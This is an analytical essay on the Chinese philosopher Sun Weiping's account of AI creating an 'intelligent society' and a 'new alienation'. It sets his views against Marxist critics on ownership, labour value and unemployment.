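# Sun Weiping on the intelligent society and its value challenges

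## Sun Weiping and the ideas behind the "intelligent society", up to 2020

Sun Weiping is a Chinese philosopher at Shanghai University who works on the theory of value and on artificial intelligence (AI). Sun argues that AI is moving humanity into an "intelligent society" (智能社会), a new form of society that follows the agricultural and industrial ones. Sun also thinks this change is dangerous, because AI may become an outside force that dominates and displaces the people who made it. Sun calls this condition the "new alienation" (新异化).

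The word "alienation" comes from Karl Marx, as does much of Sun's other vocabulary. It fits Sun's theory with some difficulty, because Marx blamed the misery of factory workers mainly on who owned the factories, whereas Sun starts from what the machines can do. Several other Chinese Marxists who write on AI still focus on ownership, and it matters a good deal whether they are right.

### A philosopher of value

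Value philosophy, or axiology, studies what value is, how people judge it and how they might settle conflicts between values. The field is young in China. Wu Xiangdong (2018), in *Chinese Philosophy of Value over the Past Four Decades*, traces its origins there to reflection on the Cultural Revolution, the decade of upheaval that ended in 1976, and to the needs of the market reforms that followed. The direct trigger was a national debate about the standard of truth, in which reformers held that practice, not Mao Zedong's words, decides whether a doctrine is true. That position readily raises the question of what counts as practice going well, and for whom.

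The usual Chinese definition says that a thing has value when it meets the needs of a subject, as bread does for a hungry person. Lu Pinyue (2017), in *再论马克思的“价值定义”与马克思主义价值哲学之重建*, thinks this definition misreads Marx, because the sentence that philosophers cite for it describes a view Marx was attacking. In Lu's view, the usefulness of things to people is a matter for science and engineering, and philosophy should study value as a relation between people, starting from the labour theory of value in *Capital*. Someone applying the usual definition to a warehouse robot would ask whether it meets human needs, while someone following Lu would ask how it affects the relation between the warehouse's owner and the people who work there. In his early writing on AI, Sun asks the first question more often than the second.

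Sun has spent a career in China's official institutions. In *The 49th Red Rock Lecture Series* (2024), Chongqing University introduced Sun as a former deputy director of the Institute of Philosophy at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research body for those fields, and a former editor-in-chief of the journal *World Philosophy*. Besides the Shanghai post, Sun holds a professorship at the academy's university and chairs the value-philosophy committee of the Chinese Association for Dialectical Materialism. According to the same notice, Sun has published 15 monographs and more than 300 papers, articles and translations, some of them in the Communist Party's newspaper and theory journal.

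The field is close to official doctrine. *价值论研究* (Research on Axiology; Sun and Chen Xinhan, 2019) includes essays on both the basic theory of value and the "socialist core values", the Party's list of approved public virtues. The state also funds work on AI through the National Social Science Fund, whose major project 19ZDA018 paid for research behind Sun's 2024 article on the intelligent society. These ties probably help explain why Sun moves so readily from philosophical diagnosis to advice for governments.

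### Two ways of dividing history

Marxists usually divide history by relations of production, meaning who owns the land, tools and factories, and on what terms everyone else works with them. The textbook sequence runs from primitive communal society through slave, feudal and capitalist society to communism, with socialism as communism's first stage. A second method classifies societies by their leading technology, and Chinese philosophers call each type a "technological social form" (技术社会形态). Sun (2024) uses this second method in *论作为新型技术社会形态的智能社会* (On the Intelligent Society as a New Form of Technological Social Form), where the sequence is fishing and hunting, agricultural, industrial and now intelligent society.

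Marx gives some support for classifying societies by their technology. In *Capital*, he held that economic epochs differ less in what people make than in how they make it and with what instruments. But in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), he also paired the hand-mill with the feudal lord and the steam-mill with the industrial capitalist, as if each technology determined who owned it. If that were strictly true, technology and forms of ownership would always change together, and a capitalist and a socialist society could not be at the same technological stage.

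The best reply comes from the twentieth century, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both industrial societies, with much the same steel mills and assembly lines but opposite systems of property. The idea that an intelligent society can be capitalist or socialist needs only this looser reading, in which technology and ownership can vary separately. A philosopher in Shanghai can then say that China and the United States are entering the same kind of society, and leave open which system will cope better.

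In *人类智能文明新形态*, Zhao Le and Mi Huaquan (2025) write that "intelligent civilisation" takes different forms under different social systems. In their view, the capitalist form has a head start, but socialism offers more room for development. Only the head start can be checked now, because the claim about socialism is a forecast.

A more awkward problem with sorting societies by technology is knowing when a new stage has begun. The ownership scheme has fairly definite markers, such as the abolition of serfdom or the expropriation of factory owners, but technology offers few. Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026), in *社会生产的自动化及其后果*, also use technology to shape their sequence, but their stages are industrial society, "technological society" and "cyber society". They argue that AI, in its mechanism, is still one stage of the automation that began with the Industrial Revolution. Sun considers it an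 epoch-making break, and the method itself provides no way to settle which division is correct.

Earlier writers had noticed that the industrial age was ending and given their own names to what came next. Sun treats these names as attempts to describe the intelligent society before it had fully arrived.

- Post-industrial society, a phrase that the American sociologist Daniel Bell made famous in 1973, is one in which services and theoretical knowledge overtake manufacturing.
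- In an information society, producing and handling information becomes the main economic activity.
- A network society, as the sociologist Manuel Castells described it in the 1990s, organises work and power through electronic networks.
- A knowledge society runs on what people know; Yao Mingming and Li Xinxin, in *An Interpretation of the Knowledge Society*, build it from knowledge workers, knowledge resources and knowledge as a productive force.

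In each of these, people still do the thinking, whereas "intelligent society" refers to a world in which machines have taken over much of it.

### Marx on alienated labour

Marx set out the theory of alienated labour in the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*. In alienation, people face what they make, and their own activity, as a foreign power. Marx found four aspects of it, all of which can be seen in a shoe factory worker who glues soles all day for a wage.

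1. The worker is alienated from the product. The shoes belong to the factory owner, and the more pairs the worker turns out, the more wealth the owner has with which to command further labour.
2. The worker is alienated from the activity. The line sets the pace and the movements. Gluing soles is something the worker puts up with in order to live, and life begins when the shift ends.
3. The worker is alienated from human nature, or what Marx called "species-being". Marx thought that people differ from other animals in being able to make things freely, to a plan of their own and beyond immediate need. On the line, this capacity shrinks to a means of staying alive.
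4. The worker is alienated from other people. The owner faces the worker as the master of the shoes and of the working day, and the person at the next bench is a rival for the job.

In *Capital*, Marx distinguished machinery from the capitalist use of machinery, and on that distinction the glue machine itself is not obviously to blame. Xiao Feng, in *《资本论》的机器观对理解人工智能应用的多重启示*, regards the criticism of that use as the most important part of Marx's view of machines, and concludes that AI's bad effects need an institutional remedy. Yuan Wei similarly argues in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* that the balance of benefit and risk ultimately depends on the mode of production.

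Liu Haijun (2021) argues this point most forcefully in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论*. Liu argues that AI should give people free time, because it raises output and reduces the labour that society needs. But private ownership separates workers from the means of production, so they become unemployed instead. Wages stay within limits while wealth grows, which widens inequality. Liu sees public ownership as the only solution.

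If Liu is right, a theory that classifies societies by technology omits the variable that causes the harm. But the shoe factory suggests a limit to this argument. If the factory were publicly owned, the shoes would no longer enrich a private owner, which would partly address the first and fourth aspects. The worker might still glue soles at the speed of the line, as many Soviet workers did, so at least the second aspect seems to depend on how the work is organised as well as on who owns the factory. In *马克思的技术批判与未来社会* (2019), another philosopher, Sun Zhouxing, sees an essential connection between Marx's criticism of capitalist society and a criticism of technology. Sun Weiping's later argument requires roughly this connection.

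### From the network society to AI

Sun was asking how technology affects morality before AI became the focus. He and Jia Xudong wrote *关于“网络社会”的道德思考* (Ethical Thinking about Internet Society) when the internet had only recently entered daily life in China. They expected a new form of social life, and they started from the standard Marxist premise that morality reflects a society's economic base and way of living, so it should change when the way of living changes.

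Li Yang and Sun (2019), in *“互联网+”与信息社会道德变革*, set out the steps by which the internet changes morality. Shareable information becomes central to the economy, and information technology remakes older industries and the labour in them. Small, flat organisations start to replace large bureaucracies. Culture flourishes, but it also appeals more to the senses and brings more conflict. These changes lead people to decide moral questions more independently and make the content of morality more open. Li and Sun also asked whether the moral change had causes other than technology, which is the question the ownership school would put to them.

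By the end of 2017, Sun had applied the same approach to AI in a chapter on ethical principles for *Reconstructing Our Orders* (2018), edited by Jin Donghan, then president of Shanghai University. The book was a response to the plan for a new generation of AI that the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued in July 2017. Staff, students and outside experts, 92 people in all, produced the book in five months, and Sun alone wrote the ethics chapter.

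The chapter presents AI as both a possible remedy for alienation and a possible new source of it. Sun first quotes Marx's claim, from the 1844 manuscript on alienated labour, that machinery throws some workers back into crude labour and turns others into machines. Sun argues that machines that can sense and judge for themselves could take over this work and release people from the alienated state that mechanical production imposed on them. Later in the chapter, Sun fears that intelligent machines may themselves be "alienated into the tools for controlling, repelling, and enslaving" people.

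Sun bases the hopeful half of the argument on free time, which Sun calls the precondition of human emancipation. Sun argues that throughout history a small group has lived off the surplus labour of the rest, and so taken their free time, and that capital does the same. Even when workers won shorter hours, employers made production more complex, and workers had to spend the extra time retraining. Sun claims that AI will raise productivity so much that capital's hold on free time will loosen, even though its greed and the ruling order stay the same. In a fully developed intelligent society, people would be masters of nature, of society and of their own fate.

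This is the weakest step in the chapter. A larger gain in productivity does not by itself change who receives the hours saved, and Sun has just explained how employers took back the earlier gains. Kou Zonglai, an economist at Fudan University, expressed a similar hope more cautiously in *AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗?* (2018), which he invited readers to take as economics or as science fiction. Kou saw three ways for people to live with AI. They could do what it cannot do, work in markets too small to be worth automating, or come to want work for its own sake, as Marx expected under communism. Kou added that the third way requires society first to resolve the conflict between social production and private ownership, a condition that Sun's chapter leaves out.

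Sun also hoped that AI would make people behave better. For example, an intelligent assistant might remind someone who has been curt with an elderly parent that they hate it when their own child is rude to them. Sun also welcomed a society in which constant recording leaves wrongdoers with "no hiding" and public opinion presses everyone to restrain bad motives. A few pages later, Sun described the same recording as a threat to privacy, which Sun considered a basic human right. Sun wanted personal data to stay absolutely confidential, but also wanted detailed records of conduct for moral supervision and for use in court. Sun conceded that there was no definite answer to this conflict.

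The chapter instead offers a set of rules for deciding. Sun argues that being able to build something does not show that engineers should build it, and that science is never neutral about value because people do it for purposes. Sun derives five principles from this: people should come first, the benefits of AI should be shared fairly, AI should be open to inspection, informed consent should be respected, and someone should be answerable for AI. Sun explained the first partly as meeting human desires and needs as far as possible, which applies the usual definition of value to a machine. An ethics commission of scientists, lawyers and other experts would apply the principles and could veto research. Superintelligent robots would carry a device to destroy themselves if they turned against human values.

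Rules of this kind do little for the people who worried Sun most. The chapter calls them the "digital poverty-stricken", those who lose their work to intelligent systems and have no realistic way back. Sun's evidence was slight: an announcement by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn that robots would replace 60,000 workers, robots working beside people at a Ford plant in Cologne, and unnamed surveys linking factory closures to suicide, drug abuse and depression. His argument, which he took from Castells, is stronger. Castells had suggested that workers might one day look back fondly on being exploited, because an exploiter at least needs them. Nobody needs the digital poor, so they have no employer to bargain with or strike against. Marx's theory of alienated labour does not quite describe their condition, because it was built around people at work, such as the shoe worker who is alienated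 in four ways but still has a job.

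## The argument that AI brings a new alienation, 2020 to 2022

In the 2018 ethics chapter, Sun expected AI either to free people from mechanical work or to become a power over them. By the end of 2020, Sun was writing mainly about the second possibility. The essay *人工智能与人的“新异化”* (Artificial Intelligence and the "New Alienation" of Human Beings) appeared in the December 2020 issue of *中国社会科学*, one of China's leading academic journals. The English article *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (Sun, 2022) is presumably a version of this essay.

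In the article's abstract, Sun starts from a pattern that Marx described. People build AI and it transforms their society, but it also becomes an external force alien to them. Marx applied this idea to wage workers, and Sun extends it to everyone who lives in a society that runs on AI, whether or not they have a job. In Sun's account, people come under the rule of intelligent systems, lose their work to them, and become unsure what separates a human from a machine. Sun describes these risks as "existing or imminent", so part of the argument is a prediction.

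### Vassals of the system

Sun argues that intelligent technology dominates people, sometimes openly and sometimes covertly, because it now supports the whole of society. In Sun's view, people are becoming the "vassals" and "slaves" of a fast-moving intelligent social system, which puts their freedom at risk.

Suppose a delivery company's software allows a courier thirty minutes for each order and docks the courier's pay for lateness. This would be open domination, and it fits Marx's account well. The courier is alienated from the activity of working, just as the shoe worker is, because someone or something else sets the pace and the route. Marx wrote in *Capital* that the conditions of labour use the workers, rather than the reverse, and that machinery makes this reversal a visible technical reality. Xiao Feng (2022) quotes the passage in *数字技术资本化与劳动新异化* (The Capitalisation of Digital Technology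 and the New Alienation of Labour), and dispatch software seems a very good example of what it describes.

Covert domination is harder to fit. Someone whose news feed shapes what they think about on the train is not at work, and can put the phone away. They may depend heavily on it, but dependence is not servitude, just as city residents are not slaves to the water supply they depend on. To justify the word "slaves", Sun would need to show that the systems make decisions people cannot contest, and that people cannot realistically leave. This is true of a courier with rent to pay, and may be true of someone whose bank and clinic deal with the public only through software. It is not obviously true of everyone, so the word seems too strong for the general case.

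Yuan argues that AI cannot become anyone's master because it does not engage in "practice", the Marxist term for the purposeful activity by which people change the world. Marx said that even the worst architect is better than the best bee in that the architect has the building in mind before starting. AI, according to Yuan, has nothing in mind and merely carries out rules or algorithms that people have set. Yuan was not replying to Sun's essay, which came out after Yuan's article reached its journal in October 2020. The only work of Sun's that the article cites is a 2017 paper, for the point that AI can take over monotonous and dangerous jobs.

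But the kind of power Marx worried about does not need a mind. Markets have no purposes, yet Marx thought they ruled the people who made them, since a slump can close a factory without anyone wanting it to. Many programs, and the many organisations that use them, could dominate people in the same way. So even if Yuan is right about the minds of machines, that would not refute Sun's claim about freedom.

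Liu poses more of a problem for Sun, because Liu agrees that things are coming to enslave people but gives a different cause. In Liu's account, AI greatly strengthens people's position as agents, but capitalists use it as a weapon of competition for profit, which reverses the gain. This is persuasive at least in the courier's case, because managers at the delivery company chose the thirty minutes.

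### Whether losing work is alienation

Sun returns to the "digital poor" in the new article. Sun argues that as intelligent systems replace human work, these people gradually lose the opportunities and values that labour offers. The global economic and social system then excludes them, and their existence becomes "empty and absurd".

This conflates a harm to equality with a harm to meaning, though a person can suffer either one alone. An heir who has never worked may find life empty while keeping a secure place in society, and a laid-off machinist who looks after three grandchildren may have plenty of purpose but no income. Sun thinks the digital poor suffer both harms, and that exclusion produces the emptiness. This is plausible for people who have built their lives around a trade, but it is a psychological claim and needs its own evidence.

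Neither harm is clearly alienation in Marx's sense, because everything the shoe worker suffers comes from doing the job. Marx wrote in 1844 that workers shun labour like the plague as soon as nothing compels them to do it, which suggests that losing a job would be a release if the income continued.

Marx had a separate term for people out of work, the "reserve army" of labour, whose presence holds down the wages of those with jobs. Yuan uses the term in discussing AI, and expects AI to displace more workers than earlier machines did because it can replace some mental as well as physical labour. Members of a reserve army are still useful to employers, even if they gain nothing from it, but the digital poor, as Sun described them in 2018, no longer have even this use. If a machine is cheaper than any human worker, an employer has no reason to threaten anyone with a human replacement.

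One could defend Sun's use of "alienation" by appealing to species-being, because people shut out of production may lose the chance to make things freely and to a plan. But a shoe worker who loses their job could still make shoes at home, given leather, tools and somebody to wear them. So the argument works only if people get the means to make things, and the respect of others for making them, mainly through paid employment. That is true of most societies today, but it is a fact about institutions, so anyone who relies on it concedes a good deal to Liu and Yuan.

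Sun has a better argument in alienation from the product. Translation software learns from human translations, so when it takes over the market, translators lose their living to a machine that was built from their own past work and belongs to someone else. Marx called machinery "dead labour", meaning past work stored up in a thing, and Yuan cites the passage in which it dominates living workers and sucks up their labour power. Displaced translators experience the domination, although the machine no longer uses their labour. This seems close enough to Marx's account to be called alienation. The argument is less convincing for a porter replaced by a warehouse robot, since the porter's work may have contributed very little to the robot. Exclusion from work is therefore alienation for some of the digital poor. For the others, "exclusion" is the more accurate term, though the harm may be just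 as great.

Other writers avoid the difficulty by looking only at people who are working. Xiao, who is also at Shanghai University, finds a "new alienation" in four kinds of digital labour:

- emotional labour that people sell through platforms
- labour in digital production systems that looks voluntary but is in fact forced
- unpaid labour that people perform as consumers of digital media
- labour under total surveillance

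*数字时代背景下的劳动异化及其消解路径* (Labour Alienation and Its Resolution Path in the Context of the Digital Age), a 2025 article, finds a digital form of each of Marx's four aspects of alienation. For example, digital products become commodities, and the labour process becomes hard to see. Both accounts are closer to Marx than Sun's is, but they hardly apply to people for whom platforms have no use.

### What robots do to the idea of a human being

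Sun argues that intelligent robots have blurred the boundary between people and machines. They unsettle human nature and people's position as conscious agents, which makes "What is man?" an urgent question again. The value at stake is dignity, and the closest of Marx's four aspects of alienation is alienation from species-being.

The match is loose, though, because Marx complained that the factory stunts a capacity people really have. A robot that can plan and talk leaves that capacity intact and only ends the human monopoly on it, just as building cars did not make people worse at running. Such robots do threaten human dignity if it depends on being the only creatures that reason, but much less if it comes from people's ability to suffer or from what they owe one another. Either way, the robots threaten a belief about human beings, which is rather different from what Marx meant by alienation.

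Yuan denies that the boundary is blurred. He argues that human practice has a purpose, creates new things, and involves awareness of oneself and of what one is doing. People also put their knowledge and wishes into the things they change, and learn from those things in turn. In his view, AI has no wishes to put into anything because it has no needs, not even an animal's need for food. He also doesn't count machine learning as real learning, because he thinks a system can do nothing outside the setting its algorithm was built for.

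On self-awareness, Yuan uses a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols. By following the rules, he produces answers that seem fluent to people outside, but he understands none of them. Yuan says that AlphaGo likewise beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 without knowing that it was playing Go. Yuan concludes that AI is a product of human powers, a "machine 2.0", and could never surpass people in every respect.

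Some of these arguments are less convincing now. The claim about creativity was doubtful even for Yuan's own example, AlphaGo, which played strong moves that its makers would not have thought of. Current models also handle a wide range of tasks that nobody specifically built them for. The points about needs and awareness are harder to dismiss, though philosophers still argue about Searle's room. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand. Sun claims only that the question of what a human being is has become pressing, while Yuan spends about a third of his article answering it.

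### "New confirmation" instead of new alienation

The most direct attack on Sun came in February 2022. Wang Shuixing (2022), in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”* (Artificial Intelligence and the "New Confirmation" of Marx's Human Essence), concludes that AI is a "new confirmation" of human nature, not a new alienation. Wang cites Sun's Chinese essay twice, first grouping it with "doomsday" theories such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's singularity and the historian Yuval Noah Harari's "useless class", and then when calling the new alienation a mere episode in the advance of history. Wang also complains that some Chinese scholars blindly follow Western academic talk. That complaint would fit Sun poorly, because Sun's central concept, like Wang's, comes from Marx.

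"Confirmation" refers to Marx's idea that people can see their own powers in what they make, as a carpenter can in a table. AI is an extraordinary creation, so it shows extraordinary human powers. Wang then argues that AI enriches human nature in each of the ways Marx described it. If the human essence is labour, AI enriches it by taking over the dull and exhausting parts and leaving the work that needs imagination and feeling. If it is social relations, smartphones have multiplied those relations across the world. Human nature also has no fixed limit, because what people can do grows with their tools, from the bow and the plough to gene editing.

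But confirmation and alienation can happen together. Marx wrote in 1844 that labour produces palaces, but hovels for the worker. The palace confirms what human beings can do, but the worker still lives in a hovel. Translation software might likewise confirm human ability while badly harming translators. Wang more or less accepts this, writing that AI both alienates and enriches people but on the whole enriches them. That claim depends on how much AI does of each, but Wang supports it mostly with general descriptions of what the technology makes possible. Some of the examples are also awkward. Wang credits the gig and platform economies with creating new forms of "free labour", while Xiao treats platforms as a source of alienated labour.

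Wang blames capital for the alienation that AI does cause. Under capitalism, Wang argues, AI makes workers superfluous, whereas in a society organised around labour the same machines would give them time for science and art. Wang concludes that AI will end wage labour and the capitalist class, and that humanity will survive. Wang also extends Marx's remark about the hand-mill and the steam-mill, adding that the "intelligent mill" will bring socialism and communism. Yet Wang also says that AI will not remove alienation by itself and that people must change the social system. These claims are consistent if AI sharpens the conflict between capital and labour until people act, which seems to be what Wang has in mind. But then AI does not guarantee socialism, because the outcome depends on what people do.

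Yuan argues that whoever owns AI decides what it is for, and that the mode of production also shapes the values by which a society judges its uses. Under capitalism, he expects displaced workers to live on meagre relief while the rich use technology to enhance their own bodies and their children's genes. Under socialism, he expects displaced workers to gain free time and everyone to share the wealth. Yuan grants that people in a socialist society could also misuse AI, for example to attack each other in private disputes, but he considers the risk small and controllable.

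That example leaves out the people in charge. An official at a publicly owned delivery company could still set the thirty-minute deadline, just as the assembly line still set the pace in Soviet factories. Public ownership could plausibly give the digital poor an income, so the ownership argument is strong where Sun writes about work. It is weaker on freedom, which also depends on who manages the system and whether anyone can challenge them. A publicly owned robot would be just as humanlike as a privately owned one, so the argument has almost no bearing on whether such robots unsettle people's idea of themselves.

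China's experience does not settle whether capital or the technology itself is to blame for AI's harms. Yuan believes China's socialist system has fundamentally defused the major risks of AI. But private companies run many of the country's biggest digital platforms, so Yuan could blame capital for any harm the platforms do, and Sun could blame the technology.

Sun has no known reply to Wang or Yuan. The abstract of the English article, which came out after both of theirs, does not mention capital or ownership. It calls for new theories of alienation and for work towards an "ideal society", so Sun allows a role for institutions without saying which ones matter. Wang has kept to the original position, still insisting in *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society, a Community with a Shared Future* (2026) that AI itself and the application of AI are different things.

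Sun's themes have spread to other writers. Wu Feiyan and Zheng Yiming (2025), in *人工智能时代人的多重异化问题探究* (An Exploration into the Multiple Alienation of Human Beings in the Era of Artificial Intelligence), also describe people who feel that algorithms control them, workers who lose their jobs to machines, and a challenge to the special position of human beings. They fear that a self-aware superintelligence would make all this worse. They add a form of alienation that is missing from Sun's abstract, in which people spend less time together because online contact largely replaces meeting in person. This is a form of Marx's alienation from other people, but the shoe worker met others every day, as bosses and as rivals for the job, while the people Wu and Zheng describe may hardly meet anyone.

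## Labour and the definition of the intelligent society, 2021 to 2024

Sun's worry about the digital poor rests on the claim that machines can now do much of the work that people do for pay, including work that once seemed possible only for humans. Sun set out this claim in April 2024 in a lecture at Chongqing University on the "labour" of intelligent systems. The word is in quotation marks because Marxists usually reserve it for people. Some of them think that anyone whose theory allows machines to fully replace human labour has given up the core of Marx's economics.

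### What the machines do

According to Chongqing University's *"Labor" of Intelligent Systems and Its Social Consequences* (2024), Sun first argued that intelligent systems develop by entirely different rules from the human species and its capacity to work, then compared their labour with human labour in its domain, attitude and status. The university's summary leaves out the details, but some of the contrasts are easy to guess. A translator needs years of training, whereas a company can copy translation software in minutes. The software doesn't get bored, and it has no legal standing to negotiate pay. In 2021, Wang Shuixing had mocked the idea of equal standing, asking whether machines with the same status as people would also marry, go shopping, demand better conditions and rise up against human rule.

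Sun's main example was cultural production, where he presented intelligent systems as primary agents, particularly in poetry and music. This poses a problem for the hopeful view of his colleague Wang Tian'en. In *马恩劳动理论的信息科技展开* (An Unfolding of Marx and Engels' Labor Theory in Information Technology, 2024), Wang argues that the labour people need to abolish is repetitive toil, which AI will gradually take over, leaving creative work that people do because they want to. But if machines also write songs, displaced workers cannot count on creative work for a living, though they could still write songs for pleasure if they had another income.

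Sun applies the same reasoning to his own profession. In *基于智能系统的人文学科“研究奇点”及其引申问题* (Intelligent Systems-Based "Research Singularity" in the Humanities and Its Implications), Sun (2024) argues that intelligent systems can, in a certain sense, already carry out research autonomously. They have limits but also advantages over human scholars, and may reach a "research singularity" at which they overtake humans. Sun is more cautious about what kind of thing such a system is, and in *The Subject Status, Rights, Responsibilities and Obligations of Intelligent Robots* (2024) he treats the standing of robots as a problem that still needs new theory. The lecture's description of a system as a primary agent in music is therefore probably a claim about who does the work, and leaves open whether the system has rights.

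### Whether a machine can create value

Three years before the lecture, Wang Shuixing (2021) had rejected the idea that machine labour is equivalent to human labour. *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* (roughly, "AI Examined through Marx's Labour Theory of Value") starts from a January 2020 case in which a Shenzhen district court ruled for the technology company Tencent against a Shanghai firm, holding that an AI-generated article counts as a work under copyright law. Wang thinks the ruling protects the people who own the program and does not show that the program creates value. People set the program's purpose, and the data it works on also come from people. The point about data fits the argument that AI can alienate people from their product, because songs by human composers are the raw material of machine-made music.

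"Value" has a technical meaning here. In Marx's labour theory, the value of a commodity is the labour time society needs to produce it with normal equipment and skill. Its use-value is what it is good for, as boots are good for keeping feet dry. Only living labour adds new value. Materials and machines pass on the value they already contain to the product, machines gradually as they wear out.

Suppose ten shoe workers each work eight hours a day and together make 80 pairs a day. The leather for each pair took one hour of labour to produce, and for simplicity, the old tools pass on no value. The factory then buys an intelligent machine that lets each worker make five times as many shoes and passes on a tenth of an hour of its value to each pair. The owner can keep all ten workers and make more shoes, or keep two and make the same number as before.

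| Per day | Before the machine | Machine, ten workers | Machine, two workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of shoes | 80 | 400 | 80 |
| Value from leather | 80 hours | 400 hours | 80 hours |
| Value from the machine | 0 hours | 40 hours | 8 hours |
| New value from labour | 80 hours | 80 hours | 16 hours |
| Total value | 160 hours | 520 hours | 104 hours |
| Value of one pair | 2 hours | 1.3 hours | 1.3 hours |

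The middle column illustrates Wang's central claim that the same labour creates the same value in the same time, with or without AI, and that only the quantity of useful things changes. The right-hand column illustrates Sun's worry, since eight people have lost their jobs. The labour theory of value is consistent with both columns, so it gives no reason to expect one over the other.

It does help explain why owners buy the machine even though it creates no value. The first factory to have one makes a pair in 1.3 hours while its rivals still need two, so the owner can sell at close to the old price and keep the difference. Once every factory has the machine, the advantage disappears. Wang quotes Marx's conclusion that surplus value, the new value that workers create but do not receive, then comes only from the workers the owner still employs. If a day's wage buys goods worth four hours of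 labour, ten workers yield 40 hours of surplus and two workers yield eight. Many Marxists therefore think that automation eventually reduces profit.

Wang also argues that workers will not become a "useless class", because no factory is truly unmanned. The shop floor may be empty, but engineers and technicians still work in the control room and the research centre. This shows that some people will still have work, but not how many, and an engineering job doesn't help a shoe worker who cannot do it. Wang also expects intelligent production to demand more of workers than before, which seems to support Sun's case. Wang accepts that society should prepare for technological unemployment, meaning work lost to automation rather than to a fall in demand.

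Wang also asks who will buy the goods if machines work but do not consume and the people they replace have no wages. Because AI has nonetheless kept spreading through industry, Wang infers that it cannot have changed where value comes from. The inference is weak, because each company gains by cutting its own wage bill even when companies as a whole lose customers as a result. AI could therefore spread for years before the shortage of buyers became obvious. Wang adds that a market made up only of property owners would soon be saturated, which is plausible for goods such as shoes but less so for data centres.

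The hardest case for the theory is a factory that depends on no human labour at any stage, even to build its machines. It would create no new value but would still produce shoes. Wang calls it absurd to imagine capitalists growing rich on surplus value created by AI, and by Marx's definition AI cannot create any. But someone who owned machines that could make almost anything would need neither surplus value to live well nor workers. This is the predicament Sun has in mind, and it would arise whether or not the machines' activity counted as creating value.

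### The forecast of unemployment

In the lecture, Sun said that automation and industrial upgrading will "inevitably lead to a surge in structural unemployment". Unemployment is structural when people cannot find work because their skills or location no longer match the available jobs, so it can persist even when the economy is growing. Sun's claim is weaker than the prediction of "absolute unemployment" that Wang Shuixing dismissed in 2022 as contrary to fact. His argument requires only that the new economy has no use for a large group of people, even if most others still have jobs.

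Economists usually approach the question by dividing jobs into tasks, a method Yi Junjian and Zhou Zikun (2026) review in *人工智能时代的中国人力资本研究* (roughly, "Research on Chinese Human Capital in the Age of AI"). AI takes over some tasks, makes people better at others, creates new ones and raises productivity. A bookkeeper might stop doing data entry, give tax advice faster and start checking the software. Whether employment falls depends on the balance of these effects, so the framework does not imply that a surge in unemployment is inevitable. Yi and Zhou think it still explains too little about how jobs, skills and incomes are changing, partly because it needs to include the decisions of firms, workers and families.

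But the usual models may be too optimistic about AI. In *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间* (roughly, "AI's Self-Learning Ability, Employment Shocks and Statutory Working Hours"), Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026) criticise researchers for treating AI like industrial robots and older automation. When they add the ability to learn to a standard task model, the expected effects on employment become worse, with possibly more unemployment and a wider gap between high and low incomes. This is probably because new tasks protect workers only while machines cannot do them, and a machine that learns may soon learn to do them too. The result is theoretical, so it supports Sun's reasoning but does not show that the surge has begun.

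Early evidence from labour markets is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or working hours in Denmark.

These results suggest that any early damage fell mainly on young people in certain occupations. Some of them may have found other work, so a decline in exposed jobs is not the same as unemployment. Sun's "inevitably" goes well beyond this evidence. But AI is improving quickly, and figures from the first few years after 2022 are a poor guide to the effects of much stronger systems.

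### The 2024 definition

Sun had used the term "intelligent society" for some years before defining it at length. It appears in the title of a 2020 article on historical materialism, which Wang Shuixing cites. In the 2024 article, Sun defines the intelligent society as the society that results when people apply information and intelligent technologies widely in the economy, politics, culture and social life, and a "paradigm of intelligentism" (智能主义范式) guides, transforms and shapes society.

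The paradigm involves reorganising society around AI as well as using it widely. In an example that is not Sun's, a clinic that buys software to read X-rays has bought a tool. If its managers later let software decide which patients come first, how long an appointment lasts and how many nurses to hire, they have reorganised the clinic around the software. Sun claims that something like this is happening in every domain at once.

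Xiao Feng (2021) had described a very similar pattern in *从机器悖论到智能悖论* (roughly, "From the Machine Paradox to the Intelligence Paradox"), where an "intelligentised paradigm" changes every field of human activity. But Xiao was writing about capitalism, in which machines first let capital appropriate the forces of nature, and intelligent technology now lets it appropriate science and data as well. Xiao would ask who owns the clinic's software and its patients' records, but Sun's definition does not include ownership.

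Sun lists four features that distinguish the intelligent society from earlier ones: digitalisation, virtualisation, intelligentisation, and human-machine collaboration or integration. The examples below come from other writers unless Sun is named.

Digitalisation turns people, things and events into records that computers can process. Shi Ying (2024), a sociologist in Shaanxi, traces its spread in *技术驱动的社会转型与中国特色社会学学科发展* (roughly, "Technology-Driven Social Transformation and the Development of Sociology with Chinese Characteristics"). China went from isolated home computers in the 1990s to internet cafés, then to broadband and smartphones. By the end of 2023, about 1.09 billion people in China went online by phone. Shi thinks the pandemic made the change obvious to everyone, because nobody could go anywhere without a green health code. The code changed social organisation as well as habits,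 since it made people's freedom of movement depend on a database.

Virtualisation moves activities that used to require people to meet onto screens. Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun give the example of university students who can take leave by showing a screenshot of a teacher's approval on the messaging app WeChat. This saves time and leaves a record, but they think it also relieves people of responsibility for one another. They similarly think that phones spare families the pain of missing each other but also take away the habit of keeping each other in mind. Shi is more neutral, observing that virtual space has weakened the ties of blood, place and occupation that long held Chinese society together.

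Intelligentisation goes further, because systems begin to make judgements as well as carry messages. Shi mentions driverless vehicles and shops without staff. Hu and Wang Xiaochun describe people as trying to combine all their other tools in AI and put AI in command of them. The automated clinic is another example, and so is the courier's thirty-minute deadline if software sets it. This feature probably matters most to Sun's fear of domination, since a nurse who can argue with a manager about the rota may have nobody to argue with if an algorithm sets it.

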